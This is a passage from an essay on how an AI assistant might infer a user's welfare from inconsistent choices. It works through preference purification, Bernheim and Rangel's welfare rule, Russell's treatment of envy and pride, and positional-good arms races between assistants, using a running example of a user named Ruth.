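Random error is a more serious problem for a machine that learns from behaviour. If someone picks the worse option by accident once in a hundred times, there is a more than 99% chance that 500 observed choices will include at least one such slip, and a single slip stops the rule from ranking the two options. In 2015 Jose Apesteguia and Miguel Ballester proposed a less strict method, which finds the ranking that comes closest to explaining all of a person's choices. This works well for occasional slips but not for a conflict like Ruth's. After a year, the assistant has seen twelve decisions to save and twelve to spend, so either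 ranking leaves twelve choices unexplained.

Bernheim and Rangel also proposed discarding some choices before applying the rule. In their original version, a choice is suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to pay attention, process information or carry out the action she wanted. Evidence that Ruth cannot control herself on the tenth might disqualify her withdrawals, but only if someone first established that she wanted to save. In 2016 Bernheim proposed a narrower test. It discards a choice only if the person misunderstood the options or their results, despite having information that contradicted her understanding, and would have chosen differently without that misunderstanding.

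Suppose Ruth withdraws the 300 believing that withdrawals are free, although the terms she received mention a charge of 10. Under Bernheim's test, the assistant can disregard this choice only if she would not have withdrawn the money had she understood the charge. If she withdraws it while looking at the balance and the charges, she has not misunderstood anything, so both her choices count and the rule still does not rank the options.

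### Looking for true preferences

When people's choices are inconsistent, many economists and philosophers try to judge welfare by what people would choose if they reasoned better. In 1977 the economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He wanted social policy to count only true preferences, and to exclude antisocial ones such as those based on envy or malice.

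The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls the modern economists' version of this idea preference purification. Economists who use it treat choices that violate the standard of rational choice as mistakes. They reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without errors of reasoning, and measure her welfare by how well she satisfies those preferences. In *Nudge* (2008), Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein rely on this idea when they recommend arranging choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". They define bad decisions as those people would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control.

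In 2001, Han Bleichrodt, Jose Luis Pinto and Peter Wakker proposed a method for calculating purified preferences. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient and has only the patient's contradictory answers to a survey about gambles with health. The doctor fits prospect theory to the answers. She then replaces the patient's decision weights with the actual probabilities, removes the extra weight on losses, and chooses the treatment with the highest expected utility. A value-learning machine that models a bias to correct for it does much the same.

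The corresponding step for Ruth's savings is to estimate her present bias and remove it. If saving is worth 1.3 to her and spending 1, her purified preference is to save, and the assistant would slow her withdrawals or suggest a locked account. But removing the bias means favoring the ranking she acts on at the start of the month, and whether to favor that ranking is the point in dispute.

Evidence about how Ruth makes each choice might help. *Which choices merit deference* discusses the case of Norah, who chooses between an apple and another snack. Suppose she chooses impulsively when food is within reach but deliberates carefully when choosing well in advance. Most versions of this approach would then infer that the apple, her choice in advance, is better for her by her own judgement. The same kind of evidence could count against saving if Ruth sets the money aside out of habit and withdraws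 it only after going carefully through her bills.

### The inner rational agent

Infante and colleagues object that purification assumes a perfectly rational agent inside each person. They develop the objection from Sunstein and Thaler's example of a cafeteria where customers tend to take whichever food is most prominent. Sunstein and Thaler argue that the manager cannot simply give customers what they would choose anyway, because their choices depend on how she arranges the counter. They therefore advise her to arrange it to make customers better off by the customers' own judgement. But this advice is useful only if customers have underlying preferences that do not depend on the arrangement.

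One customer, Joe, takes either cream cake or fruit, whichever is at the front. Infante and his co-authors then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limits of attention, knowledge, intelligence or self-control. If purification works, SuperReasoner's choice reveals Joe's underlying preference and doesn't depend on where the cake is.

SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He still has to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and his co-authors know of no argument that there must be a single correct way to do so. Like Joe, he feels inclined towards whatever is at the front of the display. He has the self-control to resist if he judges the other option better, but if his reasoning doesn't settle the choice, he breaks no principle of sound reasoning by following the inclination. His choice can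 therefore depend on the display, just as Joe's does.

A defender of purification could insist that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a preference wherever he lacked one, perhaps arbitrarily. The manager may have no way of discovering which preference he would invent, and it is unclear in what sense Joe already had it. Avoiding a money pump does not require a complete ranking either. A person who never swaps anything she owns cannot be money-pumped, although no ranking of the goods explains why she always prefers whatever she started with.

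Infante and his co-authors conclude that purification treats a human being as a rational agent trapped in a psychological shell. The shell gives the agent faulty information, makes errors in its calculations and fails to carry out its decisions. They see no psychological basis for this picture. As Kahneman argued in 1996, consistent choices need a psychological explanation as much as inconsistent ones do. Slow, reflective thinking, which some economists may be equating with the inner agent, evolved later than automatic thinking and seems mainly to support it, so there is no obvious reason to expect it to have a complete set of consistent preferences of its own.

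The doctor's calculation faces a similar objection. Prospect theory may give a 1% chance of a cure a weight of 5.5%, but a patient who has just been told that the chance is 1% does not believe it is 5.5%. The decision weight describes how people choose and need not reflect an error in their reasoning. A good fit to the patient's answers therefore does not show that she would endorse the corrected version.

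### Purification without an inner agent

Hausman replied in 2016 that purification does not require an inner agent. He described a woman who cares about her health but occasionally binges on sugar, knowing that it is bad for her and regretting it immediately afterwards. Hausman thinks it uncontroversial that she would choose fruit over cake if she were fully rational, and we can work this out from ordinary facts about her. Infante and his co-authors answered that the example makes sense only if she has an inner rational agent. That seems too strong, since the woman herself regards the binges as a mistake. But nothing in the description of Joe suggests that he regrets either choice, so Hausman's example does not solve the cafeteria problem.

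Defenders can make Hausman's reply more precise by treating rationality as coherence among a person's attitudes, however she came to have them. For example, if she intends to achieve something and believes that a certain step is necessary and up to her, rationality requires her to intend that step. Her purified preferences are the ones she would have if she met all such requirements and otherwise changed as little as possible. They need not already exist in her mind.

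Suppose that on the tenth Ruth still intends to build up her savings, knows that she must leave the 300 alone to do so, and nevertheless intends to spend it. She could become consistent by giving up either plan. Each would be a single change, so the definition may not determine which plan she should give up. Defenders can choose between them using general knowledge about what is good for people, such as that a reserve helps in an emergency. Hausman's view of welfare allows this because he regards preferences as evidence of what is good for a person, not as what makes it good. The assistant would then protect the savings, but the decisive reason would come from general beliefs about welfare, not from Ruth. If she has simply abandoned the plan to save by the tenth, her attitudes that day do not conflict, and the assistant has nothing to correct.

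Ties of this kind may be common. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, describes someone choosing among three flats.

| Flat | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Medium | Close |
| Medium-sized | Short | Far |
| Large | Long | Medium |

Suppose someone choosing a flat cares about space, commuting and nature, and prefers whichever of two flats is better on more of these counts. She can then prefer the medium-sized flat to the small one, the large to the medium-sized, and the small to the large. Thoma grants that rationality forbids this cycle. The person could break it by reversing any one of the three preferences, but neither the axioms of rational choice nor her wishes about space, commuting and nature necessarily determine which one. Similarly, someone who makes the usual Allais choices can become consistent by taking more risk in one problem or less in the other.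 An assistant that selects one consistent ranking and calls it the person's true preference is claiming to know what she prefers when that may not yet be settled.

Thoma (2020) argues in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics* that this kind of vagueness also supports Bernheim and Rangel's rule. Thoma takes a person's interests to consist in their underlying desires, such as those for security and enjoyment. If someone makes the same choice in every context, those desires probably favour one option clearly. If their choice changes with the context and they have misunderstood nothing, the desires may not be precise enough to rank the options. The rule would then accurately reflect the person's interests by not ranking the options either.

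That may be true of Ruth if she is torn between having a reserve and having a good month. It is less plausible if she knows what she wants and keeps failing to act on it. Thoma also questions whether we should correct even clear misunderstandings. If we defer to people who are wrong about what is ultimately good for them, it is not obvious why we should overrule them when they are wrong about how to get it.

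Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, trace the dispute to two principles that conflict when a person's choices depend on context. Under consumer sovereignty, whatever a person chooses in a context is best for her in that context. Under normative context-independence, what is best for her is the same in every context. Both can hold if her choices never vary. Ruth saves on the first and spends on the tenth, so consumer sovereignty implies that saving is better for her on the first and spending is better on the tenth. Normative context-independence rules this out.

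A third principle, normative individualism, ties welfare to a person's choices more loosely. One option can be better for her than another only if she would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if she would choose it in every context. This principle allows either saving or spending to be ranked higher. An assistant built on sovereignty would carry out both of Ruth's instructions, while one built on context-independence would need some further reason to favour one.

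Purification requires context-independence, which Lecouteux and Mitrouchev consider to have limited justification when behaviour itself depends on context. They call this an impossibility result but conclude only that a general strategy for finding true preferences might be impossible. More recently, in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026), they ask theorists to state which values they rely on, and propose a weaker form of consumer sovereignty that allows for errors. Designers could follow the same advice by telling users when an assistant will treat their choices as mistakes.

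### Opportunity instead of satisfaction

Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, would give up ranking outcomes by people's preferences. Under his opportunity criterion, which he proposed in 2004 and developed in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), a person is better off when she gains new options and keeps all her old ones. Sugden thinks economists should address their advice to citizens, not to a benevolent planner. Citizens who know their choices vary with context may still want others to respect those choices.

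An assistant that followed this criterion would keep the 300 available to Ruth, look for accounts that gave her more freedom, and add no delays for her own good. A locked account is harder to assess, because the offer gives her an extra option on the first, but accepting it leaves her with fewer on the tenth. The Philippine bank's clients who opened locked accounts wanted that restriction, which is hard to explain with a criterion that counts only added options as gains. The criterion also cannot rank two sets of options when neither contains the other, and it does not say which single fund an assistant should buy, which is a serious limitation for a machine that has to choose.

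Infante and his co-authors suggest another approach, which they call regularisation, for people who have to decide on someone's behalf. An economist modelling unemployment may have to assign each job seeker one home, although some have several addresses and others none. The economist adjusts the data to fit the model without claiming to have discovered where anyone truly lives. In the same way, a doctor who needs a consistent set of preferences to make a decision could construct one from a patient's contradictory answers.

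Ruth's assistant could plan as if saving were worth 1.2 to her and spending 1, and change the figures if she objected. It might make the same calculations as an assistant that purified her preferences. But it would have no grounds for telling her that a withdrawal went against what she truly wanted, because the figures would only be its own working assumption.

### True preferences in AI research

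In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which he defined partly as what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". Like Harsanyi, he imagines people with more information and better reasoning, but he also gives weight to the kind of people they want to be.

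Yudkowsky's proposal concerns humanity as a whole, but extrapolating even one person's wishes can raise the problem of SuperReasoner. He anticipated some of this when he discussed cases where the extrapolation is unpredictable, which he called spread, and cases where a person's wishes contradict one another, which he called muddle. He wanted the AI to act where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If Ruth wishes she were better at saving, an assistant designed this way would have some reason to protect the 300. It would have much less reason to intervene if further thought could lead her either way.

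A preference that looks inconsistent may be sensible. *Consistencies as meta preferences*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, considers someone who wants a certain amount of social contact in an average week. There is nothing wrong with a preference about an average, but a designer might assume that the person must either want company or not, and delete half of the preference as an error. The preference could also be a side effect of the person's other wants. The post also describes, under the heading *Do I contradict myself?*, someone whose favourite film depends on his mood and who would not want to lose his changes of mood.

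Ruth's savings may have a similar explanation. If most of her bills arrive before the tenth, she could be setting aside 300 as a reserve and spending it once she knows she doesn't need it. Her two choices would then be part of one consistent plan. The assistant couldn't tell this from the transfers alone, but it could ask her.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and colleagues reject preference satisfaction as the goal for AI. They argue, among other things, that a rational person need not maximise expected utility. They say an AI should instead follow standards that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people with a stake in those standards should negotiate them.

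Standards for assistants that handle money might require them to explain charges, carry out lawful instructions, offer a locked account to users who ask for help with saving, and refuse commissions from shops. Ruth's assistant could meet all of these standards without deciding whether she truly prefers to save. But people might also want an assistant to act in its user's best interests, as they often expect of a financial adviser, and the designer would then need some view of what those interests are. Negotiating the standards would at least open that view to public debate instead of leaving it as one company's private assumption.

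Some later proposals seem to bring purification back in another form. In *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), Joe Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for "thick models of value" that would help AI systems distinguish people's enduring values from their fleeting preferences. Ruth's wish to spend may be fleeting each time, but it has returned every month, so a machine could not tell from the wish's duration alone whether it expresses something she values.

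Horter and colleagues' 2026 method gives less weight to answers that a language model judges to be biased, which resembles Bernheim and Rangel's proposal to discard suspect choices. But it requires weaker evidence of error than Bernheim's later test, because the model can mark an answer as biased without evidence that the annotator misunderstood anything. The method also fits a single reward function, which ranks every pair of answers, whereas Bernheim and Rangel would leave some pairs unranked. A personal assistant could leave saving and spending unranked too, if it had a rule for those cases, such as following the user's latest instruction. Under that rule, it would pay out the 300 when Ruth asked for it, without concluding that spending was better for her.

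## Status-driven preferences and whether they should count

Ruth bought her 900 watch to outdo a colleague, and unlike her wish to save, that wish doesn't change with the date. It is still unclear whether it should count, particularly for a machine that must also consider the colleague.

### Positional goods and conspicuous consumption

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional good" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1977). He used it broadly, for anything that is scarce by nature or for social reasons, or that gets worse as more people use it. Examples include a house in a quiet suburb and a senior post in a large firm. Later economists, including Robert Frank, mostly kept the term for goods that people value for how they compare with what others have. In this narrower sense, the suburban house isn't positional if its owner only wants the quiet. Many goods are partly positional,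 such as a watch that its owner values both for telling the time and for being better than colleagues' watches.

Hirsch thought positional goods limit what economic growth can do for people. Even if growth gives every family a car, it can't put every family in the richest tenth. When more people get degrees, a degree does less to help someone get a good job, and a low-ranked graduate of a weak college may lose out on the kind of job her grandfather got without a degree.

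In *The Theory of the Leisure Class* (1899), Thorstein Veblen described conspicuous consumption, which is spending that shows other people what the buyer can afford. In 1950 Harvey Leibenstein gave Veblen's name to cases in which demand for a good rises with its price, and economists now call such goods Veblen goods. If Ruth's watch sold everywhere for 90, it would keep time just as well, but she might not want it because it would no longer show that she had 900 to spend. Rising demand at a higher price doesn't prove that buyers want status, however, because some of them may take the price as a sign of quality.

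### Status, envy, spite and fairness

A person who dislikes her neighbour's new car may envy him, or she may think he cheated her to get it. The formula that Fehr and Schmidt published in 1999 helps to separate such motives. For someone who receives x while another person receives y, it is

U = x − a × max(y − x, 0) − b × max(x − y, 0).

At most one of the last two terms is above zero. The number a measures how much she minds each unit by which she is behind, and b measures how much she minds each unit by which she is ahead. Fehr and Schmidt wanted to explain fairness, so they assumed that b is never negative and never larger than a. They made this assumption even though they believed that some people enjoy being ahead, which a negative b would describe.

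Suppose four people can each pay 1 to raise or lower another person's payoff by 5. Each may be behind, with 10 to the other person's 20, or ahead, with 20 to the other person's 10.

| Person | a | b | Behind: pays to take 5 away | Ahead: pays to take 5 away | Ahead: pays to give 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0 | 0 | No | No | No |
| Fair-minded | 0.6 | 0.4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Envious | 0.6 | 0 | Yes | No | No |
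| Enjoys being ahead | 0.6 | −0.4 | Yes | Yes | No |

The last three people all act alike when they are behind. If the envious person pays 1 to take 5 away from the richer person, the gap shrinks from 10 to 6. This reduces her envy by 4 × 0.6 = 2.4, which is more than the 1 she paid. An observer who sees only this choice can't tell whether she wants equality or would be happy to be the richer one.

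The formula doesn't separate status-seeking from spite. If b = −a, it simplifies to (1 + a)x − ay, so any gain to the other person makes her worse off, which is how economists usually describe spite. The two motives differ if status depends on rank rather than the size of the gap. Ruth cares only about who has the more expensive watch, so once she is ahead, she gains nothing if her colleague's watch breaks, while a spiteful person would still be pleased. Status also usually depends on an audience, whereas people can be envious or spiteful in private.

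Philosophers disagree about whether envy is hostile. Aristotle called it pain at the good fortune of others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many definitions add that the envious person wants the rival not to have the good, but others don't. Someone whose envy only makes her work harder closes the gap by gaining more herself, which harms nobody unless the good is positional.

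### How much people will give up for rank

In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 faculty, students and staff at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, the respondent earned $50,000 a year and others earned $25,000. In the other, the respondent earned $100,000 and others earned $200,000. Prices were the same in both. About half chose to earn $50,000. When the question was about vacation time, only around a fifth chose to have less in order to have more than others. *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias that collects such surveys, lists attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods in this study, and health and safety among the least positional in the pair's 2005 survey.

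These answers are weaker evidence of a wish to be ahead than they look. Fehr and Schmidt's formula gives the poorer world a value of 50 − 25b and the richer one 100 − 100a, in thousands of dollars. Someone with an a of 0.8 and a b of 0.4 values them at 40 and 20, so she picks the poorer world even though she dislikes being ahead. Some later researchers therefore added a world in which everyone has the same low income, to identify people who wanted equality. Respondents may also have doubted that prices would stay the same, since someone earning half as much as everyone else would probably have trouble buying a house in a good area.

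*Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that survey answers about relative income depend on the survey's design and on how much respondents know. It also argues that people pursue real rather than relative income when they make actual choices. Migration offers some support for this second claim, since many people move to rich countries where they start near the bottom of the income distribution. But they may compare themselves mainly with the people they left behind, in which case moving also raises their rank.

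Purchases are better evidence than imaginary worlds, but expensive products usually offer practical advantages as well as status. *Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2018) separated the two in an experiment with an Indonesian bank that sold platinum credit cards to high-income customers. The bank offered some customers the platinum card and others a plain product with identical benefits. About 21% accepted the platinum card and about 14% the plain product. J-PAL, a research centre that runs such trials, reports a sample of 835 people for this experiment in its summary, *The Demand for Status Goods in Indonesia*.

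Since the benefits were the same, the difference of seven percentage points measures the appeal of the card itself. Customers were also more likely to use platinum cards in social settings. But if the two groups were alike, about two-thirds of those who took the platinum card would have taken the plain product too, and most customers wanted neither. Solnick and Hemenway's survey measures something different from the card offer, so its figure of one half can't be compared directly with the seven points. Still, a designer who took the survey at face value would probably expect status to matter more in purchases than it did here.

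A further experiment with the bank found evidence of positional externalities, meaning that one person's purchase of a status good makes it worth less to other owners. In the last experiment, raising people's self-esteem seemed to lower their demand for status goods. Bursztyn and colleagues presented this as an established causal effect in an earlier version of the paper, but in the published version they call the evidence only suggestive. If it holds up, some people buy status goods partly to feel better about themselves, and an assistant might help them do that in a less expensive way.

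*Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) used reported happiness rather than choices, matching survey answers from roughly 10,000 Americans to average earnings in their local area. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more reported being less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as an equal fall in the person's own income, and the link was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours. If both effects are causal, an equal raise for everyone in the area would leave them about as happy as before.

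Luttmer followed the same people over several years, which helps to rule out the explanation that gloomy people live in rich areas. But people pay more for houses in those areas, so either they don't foresee comparing themselves with their neighbours or they think the schools and streets are worth it. The effect also isn't universal, since Claudia Senik found in 2004 that Russians were more satisfied when people like them earned more, perhaps because they took it as a sign of what they might soon earn themselves. An assistant choosing a home for Ruth would have to decide whether to follow what people like her buy or how satisfied they say they are afterwards.

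Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald tested whether people will pay to make others poorer. In their 2001 experiment, groups of four people earned money by betting, and the experimenters openly gave some of them extra money or better terms. Each person could then anonymously destroy the others' money, paying between 0.02 and 0.25 units of their own for each unit destroyed. About 62% destroyed some. They took the most from the richest, and many of them, especially the disadvantaged, seemed to care whether the victim deserved the money.

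At the highest price, someone who is behind one other person closes the gap by 0.75 for every 0.25 she spends, so this is worthwhile only if her a is above one third. Few of Solnick and Hemenway's respondents would have said they would pay to destroy a colleague's money, yet most of Zizzo and Oswald's subjects did this to strangers. The experiment probably exaggerates the tendency, because it hid who was responsible and gave people little else to do with their money at that stage. Subjects also considered whether others deserved their money, which suggests that some of the destruction was a protest against the experimenters' favouritism. The experiment shows that people will pay to narrow a gap, but it is weak evidence that they do so out of malice.

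### An arms race between two assistants

Suppose Ruth and her colleague each have an assistant that can buy a showpiece for 10. For each of them, being ahead is worth 15, being behind is worth -15, and a tie is worth 0. The first number in each cell is Ruth's result and the second is her colleague's.

| | Colleague doesn't buy | Colleague buys |
|---|---|---|
| **Ruth doesn't buy** | 0, 0 | −15, +5 |
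| **Ruth buys** | +5, −15 | −10, −10 |

Ruth does better by buying whether or not the colleague buys. If he doesn't, she gets 5 instead of 0, and if he does, she gets −10 instead of −15. The same is true for him, so both buy and end at −10, although they would have had 0 if neither had bought. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Both people are rational, and each assistant made the best choice for its owner whatever the other did. Better inference about what Ruth wants wouldn't help, because both assistants already have their owners' exact preferences. If Ruth's assistant decided on its own not to buy, she would be left at −15.

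The race can also continue. Say Ruth is one showpiece behind and her assistant can put her ahead by buying a better one for 10. Her position would rise from −15 to +15, so the purchase looks like a bargain. The colleague's assistant then faces the same choice. If each assistant considers only its next purchase, they can keep buying until Ruth or her colleague runs out of money. After ten purchases, the two people have spent 100 between them, though only one of them can be ahead.

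Assistants could instead make an agreement that their owners would find awkward to propose. Suppose the original game repeats every month, and each assistant promises not to buy as long as the other doesn't, and to buy every month after a breach. Breaking the agreement gains 5 once and loses 10 in each later month. If an owner multiplies the value of a result by δ for each month of delay, the agreement is worth keeping when

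10 × δ / (1 − δ) ≥ 5,

which means a δ of at least one third. Anyone who cares even moderately about next month meets this condition. It gets harder with fifty colleagues, because an assistant can't punish one of them for buying without joining a race against all the others.

### Excluding preferences from the total

A machine that weighs everyone's welfare, such as one that advises a city on planning, could ignore some preferences. *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, takes this idea from John Harsanyi, who wanted social policy to serve people's true preferences and did not count antisocial ones among them. The book reports his list of antisocial preferences as "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice".

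Harsanyi justified the exclusion by arguing that a utilitarian counts other people's preferences out of goodwill, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anyone to help that person hurt another. On this view, a malicious man still belongs to the moral community and his wish for food or company counts in full, but the preferences that come from his hostility don't count. This argument works well against sadism. It applies less clearly to Ruth, who doesn't want to hurt her colleague and would be satisfied even if he never noticed her watch, as long as everyone else did.

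In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin drew a different line, between personal preferences, which are about what the person holding them gets, and external preferences, which are about what other people get. In his example, a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and some citizens who never swim favour the pool because they admire athletes. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 favour the pool only out of admiration for swimmers. The pool wins by 60 to 50 if every preference counts, but loses by 40 to 50 if only personal ones do. Dworkin objected to the first result because it counts the swimmers twice, once for their own wish and again for their admirers' wish on their behalf.

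His rule excludes kind preferences as well as nasty ones. A mother's wish that her son should do well would add no weight to the son's own wishes. In later work, Harsanyi also moved towards excluding all external preferences.

Ruth's wish is hard to place in Dworkin's scheme because it concerns both her own watch and how it compares with her colleague's. Dworkin recognised that personal and external preferences are often mixed like this, as when a white law student wants a segregated school partly because he expects to do better there. Since no vote or market can separate the two kinds, he argued for individual rights that protect people from the results. A machine with a detailed model of each citizen might separate the two kinds better than a vote can, but it would still have to decide which part of Ruth's wish is about the colleague.

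Robert Goodin called the removal of unacceptable preferences "laundering" in a 1986 essay. Laundering removes a bad preference before the calculation, whereas rights let it in and block some of the results. Goodin thought that people's own attitudes could justify laundering, since someone may have a preference she wishes she didn't have, and ignoring it may be a way of respecting her. He also argued that people launder their own preferences when they have to defend them in public. Few people would tell a town meeting that they oppose a playground because their neighbours would enjoy it. These arguments make laundering less like censorship, but they apply only to people who would disown the preference.

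### Russell's formula

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* lists antisocial preferences among the known challenges for AI systems that aim to satisfy preferences. *Human Compatible* offers a simple model of the problem. Alice has an intrinsic well-being of w(A), which covers such things as her food, shelter and safety, and Bob has one of w(B). Alice also cares about Bob's well-being by a factor C. If E measures her envy and P her pride, her utility is

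U(A) = w(A) + C × w(B) − E × (w(B) − w(A)) + P × (w(A) − w(B))
= (1 + E + P) × w(A) + (C − E − P) × w(B).

Envy and pride lower the weight that Alice puts on Bob's well-being. Suppose her caring for Bob (C) is 0.3, her envy (E) is 0.2 and her pride (P) is 0.3. The weight on Bob's well-being is then C − E − P = −0.2, so Alice is better off when something bad happens to him, even though she cares about him. Russell concludes that pride and envy work in roughly the same way as sadism.

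Unlike Fehr and Schmidt's formula, this one has no max function, so the envy term still applies when Alice is ahead and raises her utility, and only the sum of E and P matters. Russell calls the formula somewhat oversimplified. He adds that people usually compare visible things, such as possessions, and may not see how hard the other person worked for them.

The formula has a consequence for a machine that adds up utilities. If Alice and Bob have the same coefficients, the weight on each person's well-being in the total is

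(1 + E + P) + (C − E − P) = 1 + C.

If two people have equal amounts of envy and pride, these cancel out in the total, and the machine makes the same decisions whether or not it counts them. They affect its decisions only if one person has more of them. Suppose Alice's E and P add up to 0.5, Bob has neither, and neither cares about the other. The total is then 1.5 × w(A) + 0.5 × w(B), which gives Alice's well-being three times the weight of Bob's. If the machine can raise Alice's well-being by 4 or Bob's by 10, it helps Alice, because 1.5 × 4 = 6 is more than 0.5 × 10 = 5.

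A machine that counted envy and pride would take from modest people and give to proud ones. It would also give Alice's assistant a reason to exaggerate how much she minds being behind. These seem stronger reasons for excluding these preferences than the waste of an arms race.

Kindness also distorts the total. If Bob has a caring factor of 0.5 towards a selfish Alice, her well-being gets a weight of 1.5 and his gets 1. Russell accepts this result because Bob wouldn't want the machine to change it. Dworkin's rule would restore equal weights whether the cause was kindness, pride or envy, whereas Harsanyi's original rule would do so only for pride or envy.

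Russell's recommendation varies. In *Provably Beneficial AI*, the slides for a talk, Russell (2019) proposed to "zero out" sadism, pride and envy alike. In his book, he supports only a "(cautious) thumb on the scales" against sadism and malice, and he raises two difficulties with doing the same to pride and envy. They may be essential to people's self-esteem, and they are so common that designers should think hard about the consequences of ignoring them.

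It can also be difficult to tell envy from a lack of care. An Alice with a C of 0.5 whose E and P add up to 0.2 weighs her own well-being at 1.2 and Bob's at 0.3. An Alice with a C of 0.25 and no envy or pride weighs them at 1 and 0.25. Both will give up one unit only if Bob gains more than four, so they make the same choices. Once the machine removes envy and pride, however, the first Alice should give up a unit whenever Bob gains more than two, while the second Alice's threshold stays at four.

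If envy affects Alice only when she is behind and pride only when she is ahead, observing her in both situations would help somewhat. But the machine would then have only two ratios from which to work out three unknowns, C, E and P. This is a small instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, and it means that a designer who wants to launder Alice's preferences has to assume how much she really cares about Bob.

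### Where exclusion changes the answer

In the arms race, exclusion often makes no difference. The figures below are totals for Ruth and her colleague.

| Outcome | Status counted | Status left out |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody buys | 0 | 0 |
| Both buy | −20 | −20 |
| Only Ruth buys, and being ahead is worth 15 to her | −10 | −10 |
| Only Ruth buys, and being ahead is worth 30 to her | +5 | −10 |

When only Ruth buys, her gain of 15 cancels her colleague's loss of 15, leaving a total of −10, the cost of the showpiece. A machine can reject the purchase on that basis, whether or not status is a respectable thing to want. If being ahead is worth 30 to Ruth instead of 15, the total when status counts is 30 − 15 − 10 = +5, and the machine should approve the purchase. In general, counting status favours the purchase only if the winner's gain exceeds the loser's loss by more than the cost.

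How the machine arrives at a figure like 30 therefore matters a great deal. If it uses the amount Ruth would pay, a rich person's vanity will outweigh a poor person's humiliation, because the rich person can pay more for everything. If it measures feelings instead, it has to compare how strongly two people feel, and there is no agreed way to do that.

Excluding status-driven preferences can also lead a machine to approve something it would otherwise oppose. Suppose a garden would give Ruth a net benefit of 5 but cause her neighbour 8 units of envy. If envy counts, the total is −3 and the machine advises against the garden. If it doesn't, the total is +5 and the machine approves. Most people would probably favour allowing the garden, since otherwise a sufficiently envious neighbour could veto almost any improvement in somebody else's life.

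Yet the neighbour's misery may be real. Luttmer's respondents reported being less happy, and if welfare is a person's state of mind, unhappiness caused by envy counts as much as any other kind. Someone who holds that theory could ignore the neighbour's preference that Ruth have no garden and still count his distress. The machine might then try to spare him that distress, perhaps by suggesting a hedge.

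### What a machine would lose by ignoring status

People often want status for the other things it brings. In a 2011 study, Rob Nelissen and Marijn Meijers found that about half of shoppers agreed to answer a survey when the woman asking wore a sweater with a designer logo, compared with about one in seven when she wore one without the logo. If Ruth's clients behave like those shoppers, the watch may earn back its price. Higher rank is also associated with better health. In a study of British civil servants that began in the 1960s, men in the lowest grades died at about three times the rate of men in the highest over ten years. Researchers dispute how much of this gap rank itself caused, since men in the lower grades also smoked more and earned less.

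A machine could try to count the respect and the clients while ignoring the wish to outrank others. This works for advantages that don't depend on comparison, such as politeness, which everyone can show to everyone. Ruth's extra clients, however, are as positional as her watch. They may come from a colleague with a cheaper one, and if all her colleagues wore the same watch, it would no longer bring her any.

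Some of what people value most is openly competitive. An Olympic medal would mean little if every runner received one, and runners who train for years to win it bear no malice. A machine that removed all pleasure in being ahead would remove much of what makes a race worthwhile. To avoid this, it would need some way to tell a race from a rivalry over watches. Consent may be the difference, since runners agree to compete and the colleague never agreed to compare watches with Ruth. But many people also compete for jobs and school places without having chosen to.

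Envy can also be a response to real unfairness. The philosopher John Rawls distinguished envy from resentment, which he regarded as a moral feeling. Someone who resents having less believes that the other person's advantage comes from injustice. Harsanyi's list includes resentment alongside sadism. If Ruth discovers that her colleague earns a fifth more for the same work, a machine built from that list might class her complaint as a hostile preference and ignore it. The machine couldn't tell the difference from her choices alone, since Fehr and Schmidt's parameter a has the same value for envy and for a sense of injustice. Zizzo and Oswald's subjects apparently cared about whether people deserved their money, so the machine would also need information about how each person got it.

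In 2014 Christopher Morgan-Knapp argued that envy of other people's wealth always misrepresents the situation. It treats their wealth as undeserved and also treats having less as reflecting badly on the envious person, but he argued that having less reflects badly on her only if they deserve what they have. Even if he is right and Ruth is wrong to feel diminished, she can still be right that her pay is unfair. The machine could count that unfairness directly, as a fact about her pay, but it would then need a theory of fair pay.

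Someone has to decide which preferences to exclude, and that gives them power over other people's lives. They could easily call other people's ambitions vanity and their own a love of excellence. The risk is smaller for a personal assistant, which can leave the decision about the watch to Ruth, than for a system that divides public money. Excluding sadism is also less risky than excluding pride, because almost everyone condemns sadism, while pride is nearly universal.

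### Taxing the race instead

Frank has long proposed that governments tax positional spending, a remedy that excludes nobody's preferences. His reason is that the buyer, like a polluter, harms others without compensating them.

In the game, a tax just above 5 is enough to stop both people from buying. If the showpiece costs 10 plus a tax of 6, Ruth gets 15 − 16 = −1 from buying when her colleague doesn't, compared with 0 from not buying. If he buys, she gets −16 from buying and −15 from not buying. She is better off not buying in either case, and so is he, so both end at 0 and neither pays any tax. The assistants need no new instructions, because an assistant that serves only its owner will no longer buy the showpiece.

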